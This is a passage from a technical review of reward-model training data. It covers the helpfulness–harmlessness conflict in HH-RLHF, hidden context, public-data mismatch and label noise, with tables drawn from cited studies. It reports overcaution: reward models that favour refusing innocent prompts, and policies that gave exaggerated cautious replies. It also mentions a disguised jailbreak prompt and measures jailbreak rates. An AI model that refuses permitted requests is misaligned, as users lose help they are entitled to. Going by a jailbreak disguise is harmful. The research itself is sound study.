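To test the conflict directly, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 11 mixtures, going from all helpfulness pairs to all harmlessness pairs in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 pairs.

At both extremes, accuracy on the other objective was far below the 50% that guessing would give. What the reward model learned from helpfulness pairs therefore misled it on harmlessness pairs. This makes sense, because the more forthcoming of two replies to a red-teamer is often the more harmful one.

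Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data could learn both objectives. For small models, average accuracy on the two had a distinct peak at an intermediate mix of the data and fell gradually on either side. For large models, it rose steeply as the mix moved away from all of one kind and was much flatter in between. A large model therefore needed only a modest share of each kind of data, and the exact ratio mattered little.

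The mixtures swapped pairs of one kind for pairs of the other, so a half-and-half mixture had only 21,000 of each. Having fewer relevant pairs may account for some of the accuracy that mixed models lost, but it can't explain the results below chance, because a lack of relevant data would push accuracy towards 50%, not below it.

In another experiment, the team changed the loss weight instead of the data:

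total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss, with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10.

Raising λ, the weight on the harmlessness loss, from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion. The dataset had roughly twice as many helpfulness pairs as harmlessness pairs, so if each loss term sums over its pairs, this change raised harmlessness from about 30% of the total weight to about 80%.

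Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data affected calibration as well as accuracy. Reward models trained on helpfulness data alone predicted very accurately how often people would prefer one response to another. Those trained on both were slightly underconfident, meaning they ranked pairs correctly somewhat more often than their score gaps implied.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether mixing data does harm when the objectives don't conflict. They rewrote OpenAI's summarisation comparisons as conversations in which a user asks for a summary, then trained reward models on HH-RLHF, on the summaries, and on both. Large reward models trained on both did as well on each test as those trained only on the matching dataset. Mixing itself was evidently not the problem, and the team concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is relatively unusual.

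The summarisation control is ambiguous because summarisation differs from harmlessness in two ways. Its goal is compatible with helpfulness, and its prompts are easy to recognise, since every one asks for a summary of an article. A reward model could learn a separate standard for such prompts even if it contradicted the helpfulness standard. A stricter control would use a compatible objective whose prompts look like ordinary requests.

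### Small reward models trained on one standard or both

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of the conflict. For each of six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness part and one on the whole dataset. They repeated this with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. The mixed models were trained on all the pairs that the specialised ones had, so mixing added data without removing any.

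The table gives accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs of the kind each model had trained on, so the mixed models faced both kinds.

| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135M parameters | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
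| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

Every mixed model is less accurate than both of its specialised counterparts. If mixing did no harm, its accuracy would be an average of theirs, so the gap between the mixed model and the less accurate specialised model is the minimum overall loss from mixing. In the SmolLM2 family, this minimum shrinks from 5.9 points to 3.7 and then 0.6 as the models grow, which agrees with Anthropic's finding about size. GPT-2 doesn't follow the pattern. Its largest mixed model loses at least 4.4 points, about as much as the smallest, and its results varied far more between seeds than those of the other models.

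The results on public benchmarks are more complicated. This table shows some of the average accuracies. XSTest includes both prompts that a model should refuse and innocent prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
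| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 87.4 | 17.8 | 88.4 |
| LLMBar, adversarial "neighbor" pairs | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |

The mixed model does worse than one of the specialised models on each half of XSTest, but it averages 75% over the two halves, against 51% and 52% for the specialised models. Each specialised model gets one half right by making almost the same choice every time. A developer who wants a single reward model for both kinds of prompt would choose the mixed one here. The loss on dangerous requests is more worrying, because the mixed model scores the harmful answer above the refusal in more than half the pairs.

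Tanwar and Atanasova also note that harmlessness training helped on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks better on the surface, and they take this as a sign of robustness. But the same reward models chose the worse response in 82% of AlpacaEval's easy pairs, so the models may simply give low scores to polished, forthcoming answers, which leads to the right choice when the worse response is the more polished one.

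### What the retention measure captures

To summarise how much mixed training loses, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention:

retention = (items that the mixed model and at least one specialist get right) / (items that at least one specialist gets right).

Average retention was 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. The measure compares one model with the combined successes of two, so these averages don't show that the mixed model lost about 40% of what the specialised models could do. If two specialists and a mixed model were each right on 70% of pairs and made their mistakes independently, at least one specialist would be right on 91% of the pairs, and the mixed model would be right on 70% of those. Its retention would be 0.70, although it would be exactly as accurate as either specialist.

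The retention score also counts lucky guesses as behaviour to retain. One of the lowest retention scores is 0.25 on Focus, a part of RewardBench 2 where random guessing would also give 0.25. The helpfulness-only models scored 21% on Focus and the mixed models 19%, so neither had much ability there to lose.

Mixing looks less harmful when measured by plain accuracy. Averaged over the 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models scored about 50% and the helpfulness-only models about 51%. On the eight harmlessness tasks, the mixed models trailed the harmlessness-only ones by about 10 points, but most of those tasks reward refusal, which favours a model that refuses everything. Retention also ignores items that only the mixed model gets right. Measuring retention for a second helpfulness model trained with a different seed would show how much of the shortfall comes from ordinary variation between training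 runs.

The study has better evidence of interference inside the models. For each specialised model, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50% (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either), compared with 30% for randomly drawn sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. With a 50% overlap, the shared set is about twice as large as either specific set, but this difference in size is too small to explain the gap between the accuracy drops.

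They then copied the activations of these shared neurons from each specialised model into the mixed one. An agreement score of +1 means that copying from either specialised model moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, and −1 means that the two moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the score was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two objectives apparently compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, which is almost no evidence either way. The scores that the mixed models assigned were also closer to zero, even for pairs they ranked correctly, which resembles the underconfidence that Anthropic saw.

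It is unclear how far these results apply to the reward models that large developers train. The largest model tested here has 1.7 billion parameters, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and several of the benchmark scores are no better than guessing. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model and the SmolLM2 trend both suggest that the average drop in performance from the conflict becomes small as models improve. Nobody has repeated the neuron analysis on a large reward model, so the mechanism may well differ. The small models are most useful for showing what kind of mistake to look for.

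### Reward for refusing innocent requests

One such mistake is needless refusal. The harmlessness-only reward models scored 5.8% on the harmless prompts in XSTest, so they scored the refusal higher about 94% of the time. Refusals are rarely the worse response in HH-RLHF's red-teaming data, so a reward model can fit most of that data by favoring refusals. Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 500 public reward models trained on HH-RLHF, although many presumably used both the helpfulness and harmlessness data.

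At an earlier stage of their project, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question. For instance, the policies would recommend therapy if a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Training had optimised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. Compared with the scores of responses in the training data, the policies' rewards were near the top of the range on red-teaming prompts but still ordinary on helpfulness prompts.

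Their explanation is that harmlessness is easier to learn. A policy can score very well on red-teaming prompts by replying "I can't answer that", which only requires recognising a harmful request. The pairs also show what to avoid but little that would be better than a refusal, because red-teaming conversations tend to get worse as they go on and rarely include a thoughtful response after the first turn. The team would have liked the policy to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a behaviour they called "hostage negotiation".

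"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" partly fixed the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. This prompt ratio is separate from the ratio in the reward model's data, and a developer can get it wrong even with a well-balanced reward model. For future data collection, the paper recommends having workers choose the better response instead of the more harmful one.

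*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trained a single policy to follow weights stated in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. PPO maximised the weighted sum of two reward models' scores. The harmlessness scores came from a GPT-2 reward model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy answered a user who asked which animals they could hunt for fun by listing deer, ducks and geese. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

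Lee and colleagues chose this single response as an illustration and did not publish the reward model's scores for it. Still, the policy learned to refuse while training for that reward alone, so the reward model probably scored refusals to such questions highly. The XSTest result is stronger evidence because it measures reward models directly. A developer with its own helpfulness pairs would see less of this behaviour, since the mixed models answered 64% of the innocent prompts correctly. But that is 27 points lower than without the harmlessness data, a large loss for an assistant that mostly gets innocent questions.

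### Hidden context

The missing note about which standard applied is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, meaning anything that affects the label but isn't in the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is another example. The paper derives mathematically what a reward model that outputs a single score learns when there is hidden context.

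The Borda count of a response, named after a voting rule, is the probability that a randomly drawn label ranks it above another response to the same prompt, averaged over all possible responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual pairwise loss produces scores in the same order as the Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any scores, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of responses.

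The Borda count depends on how often a response wins, not on how much better it is than the alternatives. The following example uses invented values for three responses to the question about the lock, in a mixture where 60% of labels follow the helpfulness standard and 40% follow the harmlessness standard.

| Response | Value for helpfulness | Value for harmlessness | Average value | Borda count |
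|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 10 | −100 | −34 | 0.6 |
| Advice to call a locksmith | 8 | −5 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The locksmith advice has the highest average value because it is nearly as helpful as the instructions and far less risky. But the instructions have the highest Borda count because they win every comparison under the more common standard. A modest change in the mixing ratio, to 60% harmlessness labels, would give the refusal the highest count instead. The locksmith advice never has the highest count outright in this example.

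Preference learning ranks responses correctly by their average value if the hidden context affects every response in the same random way. That condition fails here, because switching standards greatly changes the value of the instructions but does not change the value of the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the right order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would therefore not solve the problem.

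The context in HH-RLHF is only partly hidden, because the prompt usually makes clear which standard applies. The theory should matter most where a prompt is misleading. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. One example asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. They paired each prompt with a safe response and a harmful one, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher.

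| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

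Adding the harmlessness data to the helpfulness data halved the jailbreak rate but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 4.4 points, which is negative transfer if helpfulness is the target. Adding the helpfulness data to the harmlessness data raised the jailbreak rate from 3.7% to 25.1%. The reward model trained only on harmlessness data scored at chance on helpfulness pairs, while the one in Anthropic's experiment scored far below chance, so the strength of the conflict seems to vary with the model and the test pairs.

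The last four rows use distributional preference learning, the method that gives the paper its name. Instead of one score, the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the loss for a pair is

loss = −log Φ( (μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(s_chosen² + s_rejected²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. If labels on similar responses disagree, the model can reduce its loss by widening the range. A large s therefore marks responses on which the standards diverge.

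A cautious developer can then rank responses by the low end of their score range. For a normal distribution, the score that a response exceeds 99% of the time is μ − 2.33s. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a refusal has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking by the mean favors the harmful answer, but the cautious rule favors the refusal, which scores 0.3 compared with −1.5 for the harmful answer. In the experiment, this rule cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. That was about 12 percentage points lower than the standard reward model's rate on the same data, while helpfulness accuracy was 2 points lower. Without the cautious rule, both versions were worse on jailbreaks than the standard model.

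The method can also detect a conflict in a mixture. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. A developer could compare r² before and after adding a public dataset and treat a sharp fall as a warning that the new labels follow a different standard. The categorical version gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so r² is only comparable within one version.

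### The conflict depends on the datasets

Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict more in some datasets than in others. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, in both orders, using four public datasets. They used no separate reward model and did not mix the data for the two objectives. They measured accuracy as the percentage of held-out pairs on which training increased the policy's preference for the chosen response relative to the original model. A score of 50% means no overall change.

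| Dataset and order of training | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 1 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 | 59.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 73.5 | 95.4 |
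| UltraFeedback: instruction following, honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 | 87.9 |

With HH-RLHF, training on either objective pushed the other below 50%, and the second stage of training undid part of the first. With UltraFeedback, training on instruction following also taught honesty, and the second stage improved both. This may partly be because UltraFeedback's ratings of different qualities come from a language model and probably overlap a good deal. Training on honesty alone gave a higher score on instruction following than on honesty.

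PKU-SafeRLHF is the most useful comparison because it also covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on its helpfulness pairs raised the harmlessness score to 73.5%. According to Bhandari and colleagues, the responses labeled more helpful are mostly benign, so preferring them does not require preferring harmful answers. The sharp opposition in HH-RLHF therefore seems to come partly from how Anthropic collected the data. Some conflict remained in PKU-SafeRLHF, however, since later harmlessness training still lowered helpfulness by 10 points.

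Bhandari and colleagues found no pair with opposite labels in their HH-RLHF training sets, and fewer than 1% of prompts occurred in both the helpfulness and harmlessness data. The interference must therefore come from how the model generalises between different prompts, so developers cannot remove it by deleting contradictory duplicates.

They also checked whether the two objectives pulled the model's parameters in opposite directions by measuring the cosine between the objectives' gradients, which is −1 for exactly opposed updates and 0 for unrelated ones. The values for HH-RLHF were −0.004 and −0.007, so they found little evidence of direct opposition. But the values for UltraFeedback were also within 0.004 of zero, even though each objective clearly helped the other there, so a near-zero cosine can't rule out a conflict.

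Training in stages probably makes the losses look larger than they would be with a pooled dataset. The second stage includes no pairs for the first objective, so the model can forget what it learned in the first stage. A pooled dataset provides both kinds of pair throughout training.

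## Public data written by other models

A public dataset may apply the same standard as a developer's own labellers, but other language models usually wrote its responses. A reward model trained on those responses may learn to tell good from bad in text unlike anything the developer's policy produces. This distribution mismatch can hurt the reward model even if every label is correct.

### How a useful cue stops working

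During RLHF, the reward model ranks responses that all come from the current policy and so share its style, typical length and level of competence. Public preference pairs often compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a crude cue may be all the reward model needs in training to separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

Suppose that in 60% of public pairs only the rejected response is unfinished, and that in the rest both responses are complete. A reward model that has learned only to check for completeness gets that 60% right and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 80%. Now suppose the developer's policy leaves 2% of its answers unfinished. Completeness is still a valid cue, but two of the policy's responses to the same prompt will differ in it only about 4% of the time, so accuracy falls to 52%. RLHF makes this worse, because the policy learns to avoid the faults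 that the reward model can detect.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that a reward model's accuracy fell on unfamiliar prompts and fell further on unfamiliar responses. Its calibration was excellent on responses very different from its training data, but it was overconfident about responses that were only somewhat different. One chatbot's answers are probably only somewhat different from another's, so a developer can't rely on the reward model's uncertainty as a warning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that on reasoning tasks Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps, while Qwen models write longer responses, so a reward model trained on Qwen-style reasoning may misjudge Llama's.

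A developer who adds public pairs to in-house ones is in a better position, because the reward model still learns the finer distinctions from the in-house pairs. Mismatched pairs should then mostly waste training effort. They do harm if a cue that predicts the preferred response in the public data predicts the rejected one in the developer's own, or if there are so many of them that the reward model learns little else.

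### Baichuan's change of practice

In 2023, the Chinese company Baichuan left other models' responses out of its reward model's training data. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes generating responses with Baichuan 2 models of different sizes and training stages, which gave some variety within one family. It reports that responses from public datasets or commercial models had not made the reward model more accurate.

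Baichuan reported no gain, which is a weaker finding than harm. This is compatible with Meta's claim that public data caused no negative transfer, since both would be true if the data had no effect. Baichuan published no figures and did not specify how much outside data it tried or which test it used. If the test pairs also came from Baichuan models, as seems likely, the test could not have shown whether outside data helped with unfamiliar responses.

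The reward model's accuracy ranged from 54.5% on pairs that annotators could hardly tell apart to 81.5% on pairs with a clear winner, so it had the most room to improve on close comparisons between Baichuan's own responses. It would learn little about those from pairs that compare a good outside model's response with a poor one's, which may be why such pairs didn't help.

A year later the company did use public data. In *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) still took their main preference data from their own models, sampling five responses per prompt from the three most advanced ones. But most of their annotations were in Chinese, so they added HH-RLHF, HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and the Stanford Human Preferences data to improve the reward model in other languages. The report doesn't compare results with and without the public pairs.

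Baichuan also gave some of these pairs a smaller role in training. Its annotators scored each response as well as ranking it, and the loss used both kinds of label:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) + α × [ (r(x, chosen) − s_chosen)² + (r(x, rejected) − s_rejected)² ],

where s is the annotated score on a normalised scale and α sets the weight of the second term. For public pairs without such scores, including HH-RLHF, Baichuan set α to zero. These pairs could influence which response ranked higher and by how much, but Baichuan's own annotations determined what counted as a good score in absolute terms.

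### How reward models fare on another dataset

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how well one preference dataset substitutes for another. They trained reward models on each of three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, then tested each model on all the datasets of the same kind. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the original labels. RAIL is a small dataset labelled on several responsible-AI criteria.

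| Training data | Tokens per chosen response | Pairs where the chosen response is longer | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 389 | 56% | 79.3 | Anthropic Helpful 61.0, UltraFeedback 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 56 | 59% | 72.6 | HelpSteer3 67.8, UltraFeedback 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 275 | 56% | 77.3 | HelpSteer3 71.3, Anthropic Helpful 64.7 |
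| Anthropic Harmless | 38 | 43% | 72.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF 92.6, RAIL 90.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 82 | 38% | 89.3 | Anthropic Harmless 64.9, RAIL 81.2 |
| RAIL | 47 | 34% | 91.1 | Anthropic Harmless 70.2, PKU-SafeRLHF 96.5 |

The datasets differ greatly in length. Chosen responses in HelpSteer3 are seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and its prompts are more than three times as long. The longer response is the chosen one slightly more than half the time in the helpfulness datasets, but less than half the time in the harmlessness datasets.

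Reward models trained on a different dataset were on average 5.2 points less accurate than those trained on the target dataset, across Llama and a similar Qwen model. The average loss was 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training on either of the other two harmlessness datasets gave better results than training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. But training on PKU-SafeRLHF led to a loss of nearly 8 points on Anthropic Harmless. A developer therefore can't tell how well a public dataset will transfer from how different it looks, or assume that good transfer in one direction means good transfer in the other.

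The study was mainly about weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller one's labels. This setup is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on half of each dataset, had it relabel the other half, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model on those labels. With HelpSteer3, the large model reached 75.7% on that dataset's own test, better than the smaller model's 74.0%. On Anthropic Helpful it scored only 54.4%, not far above chance.

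A variant of the method that encourages confident predictions had the opposite result. Its accuracy fell to 71.9% on HelpSteer3, below the teacher's, but rose to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Anyone choosing between the two methods by accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs would have picked the one that transferred worse. A developer could make the same mistake by comparing data mixtures on held-out pairs from a public source when the policy writes quite different text.

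To improve transfer, Le and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the reward model's internal representations close to those of the original language model. This raised accuracy to 77.6% on HelpSteer3 and 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful. On unfamiliar datasets, it reduced the average loss caused by weak labels from 1.2 points with the plain method to 0.2. The 5.2-point loss remained because it occurs even with the original labels.

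In a small best-of-4 selection test on UltraFeedback, a plain weak-to-strong model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best response 53.6% of the time. The rate was 45.2% for the model trained on HelpSteer3 and 44.2% for the one trained on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 25% for guessing. Mismatch therefore also affects which responses a developer would keep.

These experiments replace one dataset with another without mixing them, so the losses don't measure negative transfer. Prompts, response styles and labelling rules also change with the dataset. For example, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people labelled HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences, so some of the 5.2 points probably reflects different standards rather than who wrote the responses.

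### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the responses while keeping the prompts fixed. They built preference pairs for 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways, then used DPO to train six policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each set of pairs. To test safety, they gave each policy 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. GPT-4o rated the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and they counted a 5 as a successful attack.

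| How the pairs were made | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six policies |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the policy itself, ranked by a reward model | 16% | 14% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 30% | 22% |
| Original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with human labels | 27% | 26% |
| Best and worst from a pool of six similar-sized models, ranked by a reward model | 26% | 28% |
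| Chosen from GPT-4o, rejected from the policy | 56% | 54% |
| Chosen from a larger open model, rejected from the policy | 50% | 55% |
| Chosen from the original dataset, rejected from the policy | 64% | 57% |

The policy's own responses gave the lowest attack rate for all six policies. A 10-point difference on 100 requests could be chance for a single policy, but is unlikely to be when it recurs in all six. Repeating the experiment with harmful prompts from HH-RLHF gave a similar pattern. The choice of data made almost no difference on five general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

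The original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are closest to what a developer gets by downloading public data, since other models wrote both responses. They did worse than the policy's own responses by 11 points on average, though their labels also came from a different source. Much worse results, averaging above 50%, came from pairs in which the policy wrote every rejected response and none of the chosen ones. Outside text seems to do much more harm when it appears on only one side of the comparison.

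Wang and colleagues argue that preference pairs with chosen responses written by another model let the policy learn which model wrote a response instead of whether it is safe. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, much faster than one would expect a model to learn a subtle idea of safety. The loss fell slowly with self-generated pairs. They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, with scores close to 1 for one group and 0 for the other, but the scores overlapped considerably for the self-generated pairs.

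Across all the policies and datasets, attack rates were lowest when the pairs were moderately hard to separate. When the classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, the labels may have been too inconsistent to be much use for training.

The researchers could not identify the cue. They started with the pairs whose chosen responses came from the original dataset, which gave an attack rate of 51% for the policy they used. They then removed one possible cue at a time. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%, removing formatting marks gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt gave 53%. Correcting for length alone might therefore not fix the problem. The safety test also contains only harmful requests, so a policy that refused everything would get a perfect score.

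### What carries over from DPO to reward models

DPO has no separate reward model. It treats the policy's own probabilities as a score,

implicit score = β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a copy from before training, and β is a constant. The score is high if training has made the response more likely. The policy can therefore reduce its loss by making GPT-4o's phrasing more likely and its own less likely, whether or not it becomes safer. It does not write new responses during training, so nothing in the process reveals the mistake.

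A scalar reward model can learn the same shortcut, but the consequences differ. It would later score responses that all come from one policy, so a cue that identifies the writer would hardly distinguish them. The scores would probably be uninformative or favor responses that sound like GPT-4o. In-house pairs in the mixture would also discourage the shortcut, because the cue doesn't predict the label in those pairs.

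Scalar reward models also seem to handle unfamiliar text better than DPO's implicit scores do. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on responses from two versions of Llama 3. The implicit score was consistently less accurate than a separate reward model, on these responses and on unfamiliar prompts. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports a drop of up to 7% for implicit scores when a different policy wrote the responses. The attack rates in *More is Less* therefore probably overstate the damage that the same pairs would do to a reward model.

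The practical warning still applies. Before adding a public dataset, a developer can train a small classifier to predict the label from the response, and be suspicious of the dataset if the classifier succeeds too easily.

### Adapting old pairs to new responses

The direct way to fix the mismatch is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, as Meta did every week for Llama 2, but this is slow and expensive. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) both describe MetaRM, a method intended to get more out of existing labels.

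One reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses as the policy moved away from its starting point. Small score differences are a problem for training as well as for ranking. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) cites proofs that when the scores for a prompt vary little, the policy learns slowly because the gradient is close to zero.

MetaRM measures how well the reward model separates k new responses to the same prompt:

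J = (2 / k²) × the sum of σ( |r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)| ) over all pairs of responses.

With two responses, J is 0.25 if their scores are equal and 0.44 if they differ by 2. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute J on unlabelled responses from the current policy.
2. Move the reward model's parameters a small distance in the direction that increases J.
3. Compute the ordinary pairwise loss on the old labelled pairs, using these temporary parameters.
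4. Apply the resulting gradient to the original parameters.

For a small move of size η, the loss in the third part is approximately

loss(old parameters) + η × (gradient of the loss · gradient of J).

The added term is lowest where the two gradients point in opposite directions, which means reducing the loss on old pairs also spreads out the scores of new responses. Both papers interpret this as learning more from the old pairs that help distinguish new responses and less from the others.

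The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, alternating between updating the reward model and training the policy with PPO. Human judges compared the policy's responses to 100 prompts with those of the model before RLHF. On harmlessness, they preferred the policy's responses 48% of the time after one round, 63% after two and 72% after three, and most of the rest were ties. The share fell to 68% in the fourth round, although the reward was still rising. Helpfulness also peaked in the third round, and summarisation peaked in the fourth.

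The best MetaRM policies also beat ordinary PPO, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness. But the MetaRM policy in that comparison came from the third round, while the PPO policy appears to have had only one, so extra training may explain part of the advantage. The method also helped on prompts from two other public datasets, OASST1 and PKU-SafeRLHF, without new preference labels, though the gains were slightly smaller.

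A more basic weakness is that J does not use preference labels. It increases whenever scores move apart, even when the worse response's score rises. Only the old pairs show which response is better, so a reward model trained with MetaRM cannot learn a distinction that they lack. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the old data was about the same with and without MetaRM, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have seen no reason to use the method.

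Data from one policy can still be useful for another. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) repeatedly retrained a reward model on new pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as that policy improved. A different policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, then scored up to 4.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, when trained with the updated reward model than with the original. What the reward model learned from Llama's responses evidently also applied to Mistral's, so a difference in model family is not by itself enough reason to reject a public dataset.

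## Label errors and differing standards in public data

A public preference pair can have exactly the prompt and responses a developer needs and still do harm if the labeller made a mistake or followed a standard that the developer's own labellers would reject. Random mistakes mostly weaken what the reward model learns, while a consistently different standard teaches it to rank responses in ways the developer doesn't want.

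### Random flips and reversed standards

Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B. With accurate labels, the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores A 2.20 higher than B. If random mistakes flip 20% of the labels, 74% of them still favour A, and the gap that minimises the loss shrinks to 1.05. With 40% flipped, 58% still favour A and the gap shrinks to 0.32. Most labels favour A as long as mistakes flip fewer than half of them, so a large enough dataset would still produce the right ranking.

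Real datasets are limited, and noisy labels can then do mild harm. Take a close preference, with n accurate in-house labels and m public labels of which a share e is flipped. If every label counts as one vote, the mixture is worth roughly

equivalent accurate labels = (n + (1 − 2e) × m)² / (n + m).

With 10,000 public and 10,000 in-house labels, the mixture is equivalent to 12,800 accurate labels if 20% of the public ones are flipped, 9,800 at 30% and 7,200 at 40%. Above about 29%, the developer would do better without the public data. This harm occurs because the loss gives noisy and accurate labels equal weight, so a lower weight on the public pairs would remove it.

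Differing standards do more damage than label errors. Suppose someone asks about medication, and the in-house guidelines prefer a short answer with a warning, while public labellers always prefer a refusal. Such questions make up 30% of both datasets, and the labellers follow the in-house standard on everything else. If a developer adds 20,000 public pairs to 10,000 in-house ones, the medication questions have 3,000 labels for the answer and 6,000 for the refusal. A reward model that can't tell the sources apart learns to score the refusal 0.69 higher than the answer, which is wrong by the in-house guidelines on every such question.

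If random mistakes had flipped 30% of the public labels instead, 7,200 labels on medication questions would favour the answer and 1,800 the refusal, for a gap of 1.39 in the right direction. In both cases the public labels match the in-house standard 70% of the time, so you can't tell from the agreement rate which problem a dataset has. The reward model's accuracy on each type of pair is a better clue, because random errors pull it towards 50% and only a consistent difference in standards pushes it well below 50%.

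### How noisy is HH-RLHF?

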